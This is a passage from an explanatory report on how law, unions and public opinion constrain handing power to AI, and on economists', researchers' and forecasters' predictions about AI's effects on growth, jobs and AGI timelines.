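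Administrative law is another obstacle, because citizens can usually demand reasons for a decision and appeal against it. Germany allows an authority to issue a fully automatic decision only if legislation permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion. A tax office can therefore automate a simple assessment, but an official has to make any decision that calls for judgement.

EU data-protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that seriously affects them. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if a bank relies heavily on the score when it refuses a loan, even though the bank makes the final choice. The ruling matters because it covers cases where people hand decisions to software by routinely following its output, which a rule based only on who formally makes the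 decision would miss.

Giving AI a share of sovereignty would be harder still, because elected politicians would have to vote to reduce their own power. An AI veto over nuclear launches would limit the president's role as commander-in-chief, so it would probably require an amendment to the US Constitution. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so 13 states could block it.

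Unions can delay the earlier steps. German works councils, which represent a firm's employees, have a legal say over the introduction of technology that can monitor staff, which includes most software that could manage them. A New York law of December 2024 requires human oversight when state agencies use certain automated systems, and protects state employees from losing their jobs to them.

Public opinion on giving AI political power is unsettled. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51% of Europeans supported replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Voters were less keen in the British general election of 2024, when a businessman stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to let an AI system, guided by local people, shape his policies. He received 179 votes and came last. Voters who reject an AI candidate may still elect politicians who follow AI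 advice, so public opposition is likely to slow a legal transfer of power to AI much more than a gradual one in which politicians come to rely on its advice.

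## What economists, AI researchers and forecasters expect

Most economists expect people to keep doing most paid work until at least 2050, even if AI becomes extremely capable by 2030. People would then retain much of the bargaining power they have because their work is needed. The main evidence is a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting surveys, with economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities.

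### Economists' forecasts for a world with very capable AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

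Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, it can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer-service agents, and does years of research in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people. The scenarios cover only capabilities, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation or practical difficulties could delay the use of these capabilities.

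On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the slow one 38.6%. The table shows their median forecasts for the United States, first taking all possibilities into account and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

| Measure | Recent value | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
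| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% or 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

(The working paper gives both participation figures for 2030. The growth figures are averages for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, so the first covers mostly years before AI reaches the level described.)

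If 55% of adults were working or looking for work in 2050 and 6% of those were unemployed, about 52% of adults would have jobs. In *AI 2040*, only 17% or 8% of adults have jobs before 2040. Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario with the slow one and attribute roughly 10 million of the people missing from the workforce to AI. Most of the others would be missing anyway because the population is ageing.

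The AI specialists expected more change. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast was for growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, and they expected 8% unemployment and a labour share of 40% in 2050. The economists were much less certain than their medians suggest. Their combined forecasts for the rapid scenario give about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be in the labour force in 2050.

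### When experts expect AGI, and how the wording changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of experts, which it questioned about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as a person.

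The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. People often quote these dates without the condition. Once the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 falls to about 40%, and AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. Yet on average the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to agriculture's.

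AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest survey in September 2026, but the 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

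The researchers gave a later date, 2098, for an even chance that machines could take over every *occupation*. That date should be no later than the one for tasks, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also take over every occupation. The gap between the dates is 56 years, down from 69 in the 2023 survey (2047 and 2116). AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large. Perhaps "task" makes people think of translating a letter, while "occupation" makes them think of a judge or a nurse. Quoting only one of the dates can make AI researchers seem either excited or unimpressed.

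Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, gives earlier dates. Its main AGI question requires a single system to pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model car with a robot. In January 2026, FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* gave the site's median as 2033, and by late July it was October 2032. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition as too strict, because a remote worker doesn't need to build model cars. It also calls the definition too lax, because none of the tests requires long independent work, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

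Two smaller surveys also produced early dates. In the 2025 edition of a survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work as well as a well-educated person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought it already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years, but 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

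| Who answered, and when | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
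| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A system that passes four tests, one with a robot | October 2032 |
| Volunteers in the 2025 forecasting survey | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Cybernews' researchers, October 2026 | AI as good as a well-educated person at many kinds of intellectual work | 2029–2031 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's own report also had a wording problem. It said that the institute's panel gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but the institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of 2030. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they thought that many of their colleagues would choose "rapid". The institute corrected the report after critics, including titotal, pointed this out, according to the comments beneath its *Introducing LEAP*.

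Well-known forecasters also tend to move their dates together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks a group of them and shows that only one moved his date earlier during 2025. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They were probably reacting to the same new models, so their changes are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate discoveries would be.

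None of these medians rules out very fast progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that people should take seriously the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research within a few years. It acknowledges that GPT-6 still fails at some research debugging that takes experienced people hours or days. A reader can accept the paper's argument and still think AGI is more likely to arrive after 2040 than before, since even a 15% chance of something so disruptive deserves attention.

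### Why economists expect 3.5% growth when *AI 2040* has 85%

The median economist expects economic growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. At that rate, output would take 20 years to double. *AI 2040* describes growth of about 85% a year in the early 2030s.

The two sides may simply have **different AI in mind**. Karger and colleagues found that respondents who departed from the text of the rapid scenario usually assumed slower progress in robots than it described. Published growth models also suggest that the assumed AI matters a great deal. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 estimates of AI's effect on growth. Twelve are at most 2.8 percentage points a year. The other two are 18%, from Korinek and Suh's model with full automation within 20 years, and 30%, from Epoch AI's GATE model. Nothing lies in between,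 and only those two models have machines eventually doing nearly everything. (Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't personally expect 30% growth over the next ten years.)

Karger and colleagues conclude instead that economists disagree more about the effects of a given level of AI than about which level it will reach. Disagreement about effects accounted for 16.1% of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about the level of AI accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show whether two economists imagined the same AI when they read "rapid". It also groups AI that only just meets the definition of the rapid scenario with anything more advanced. The results are good evidence that economists disagree with one another about AI's economic effects, but weaker evidence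 about why they disagree with the AI Futures Project.

Bottlenecks could explain the economists' figure, but only under strict assumptions. The table applies the formula from a task model like Korinek and colleagues' to the years 2030 to 2050. The baseline is growth of 1.7% a year, the typical official long-run forecast, and the assumption is that AI does a given share of all work at no cost by 2050. The 30% in the first row is Sevilla and Edelman's estimate of the share of American working time spent on tasks that people can do entirely remotely.

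| Share of work AI does at no cost | Yearly growth if other tasks can't be replaced at all | Yearly growth if they can be partly replaced (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (fully remote tasks) | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| 62.4% (all cognitive occupations) | 6.8% | 12.2% |

The economists' median of 3.5% matches the strictest case, and the AI specialists' 5.3% is close to the adjacent case. The match is partly luck, but it shows that to expect 3.5%, someone has to believe that AI will take over remote tasks and little else for 20 years, and that its output cannot make up at all for scarce human work. The rapid scenario describes AI that can do far more.

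Economists most often gave slow adoption as their reason, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Their other answers fit this explanation, since even in the rapid scenario they expect generative AI to assist with only about a quarter of working hours in 2030. Slow adoption is a reasonable defence of the 2030 forecast but a weaker one of the forecast for 2045–2049, when AI as cheap and reliable as people would have been available for at least 15 years. Sevilla and Edelman expect most people to learn about a new AI ability within a year or two, perhaps within months.

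Robots probably account for most of the difference between about 10% growth and 85%. In a discussion recorded in 2025, Sevilla and Edelman expected AI to be able to do all cognitive work by about 2034 or 2035, and thought this could bring growth of about 10% a year for several years. In the task model, output would double if the 30% of work that is fully remote became free. Spread over ten years, that gives growth of about 9% a year, so their figure is plausible.

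Sevilla doesn't think automating remote work could bring growth of 30% a year without robots. Edelman is less sure, because AI might make robots much cheaper to develop. In their account, companies start building robots in large numbers around 2035 and have hundreds of millions or even billions of them by 2038. They say their ability to forecast breaks down by 2040. *AI 2040* puts its robot boom several years earlier. The economists also expect robots to matter, mainly by replacing workers. In the rapid scenario, skilled trades and industrial jobs fall from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050.

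Measurement could explain some of the gap. Ray Kurzweil argues that GDP misses most of the value of free digital services. FAI quotes his estimate that Americans got over $1 trillion of value from social media in 2019, when the advertising on it contributed about $36 billion to GDP. But $1 trillion was only about 5% of American output that year, and it had built up over more than a decade, so counting it would have raised growth by less than half a percentage point a year. Measurement could matter more if growth became very fast, because statisticians give little weight to goods that have become almost free. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), some respondents who expected the highest growth doubted that GDP would still mean much.

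The remaining possible explanation is habit. The survey showed respondents a chart of past growth beside each question, and Karger and colleagues suspect that it pulled forecasts towards the past. Some economists also argued that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. That is a good reason to doubt such growth in general, but a poor one when the question already assumes unprecedented progress in AI. In February 2026, the institute's standing panel thought rapid progress more likely than the earlier respondents had, but made almost the same economic forecasts. This suggests that people's opinions about AI have surprisingly little influence on their growth forecasts.

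The rapid scenario, taken literally, therefore implies growth well above 3.5% by the 2040s, unless adoption is exceptionally slow. Reaching 85% in the early 2030s would also require an enormous number of robots within a few years.

### How far to trust each group

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI improves on tests. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

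The same thing happened during this spring's survey. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 3 hours 6 minutes. The median expert also gave an even chance that an 8-hour horizon would arrive by 2030. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about one and a half doublings, or less than a year even at the slowest rate METR has reported.

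Predictions of what machines would do to work have more often been too bold than too cautious. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) includes a 1965 claim by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The archive is anonymous, and because it collects only failures, it can't show how often such predictions are wrong. Elon Musk said in 2019 Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla launched a small service in one city in 2025, with safety monitors in the cars.

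The best-known apparent failure is a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They gave accountants a 94% chance of being automated. The number of Americans in work has since risen from about 144 million to 163.6 million, but Frey and Osborne were estimating which jobs machines could technically do, not how many would disappear. Many readers missed the difference, and anyone who turns a predicted date for AGI directly into a date for mass unemployment makes the same mistake.

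These errors are compatible, because AI can improve faster than experts expect while employers change more slowly than technologists expect. They suggest that the experts' AGI dates should be somewhat earlier, but not that forecast job losses should move earlier by the same amount.

Each group's sample may also be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. Only two economists in the final sample were in the "well-known" category, which included Nobel laureates. The sample was younger and more European than the economists invited, although adjusting for this made little difference to most results. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. People who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus tend to be unusually interested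 in it.

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political questions that were settled within months, and it's unclear how well that skill carries over to forecasting technology in 2050. Economists know most about adoption and past growth, but an economist who forecasts 50% growth could lose professional respect, while one who forecasts 3% risks very little. Economists' views may be shifting. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) cites a New York Times report that they are starting to take the possibility of AI disrupting the job market seriously.

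### Predictions by the heads of AI companies

Company leaders see unreleased models and know their own plans, but they also need investors to believe that AI will soon be worth trillions. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the World Economic Forum that AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compares this prediction with the expert panel's forecasts of much slower progress. It also reports that Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In October 2026, only 5.9% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought that superintelligence existed.

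In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years and eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026. For it to reach even 10% by May 2030, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work, an increase of roughly 235,000 a month. His warning roughly matches the extreme scenario of Anthropic's own economists. Employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs has fallen, as he predicted, but by much less than half, and AI may not be the cause.

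Other leaders made claims that are much harder to check because, as Karger and colleagues quote them, they include no numbers or dates. Sam Altman of OpenAI has predicted that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear, and Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, has predicted that AI "will eliminate jobs". Dimon doesn't sell AI, so he has less to gain from exaggerating its effects.

Technologists' forecasts of growth have a poor record so far. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could soon grow by more than 3.5% a year. FAI found that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Musk has since forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and said that triple-digit growth is possible in about five years. FAI quoted him in January 2026, so the first deadline will have passed by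 the middle of 2027. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026.
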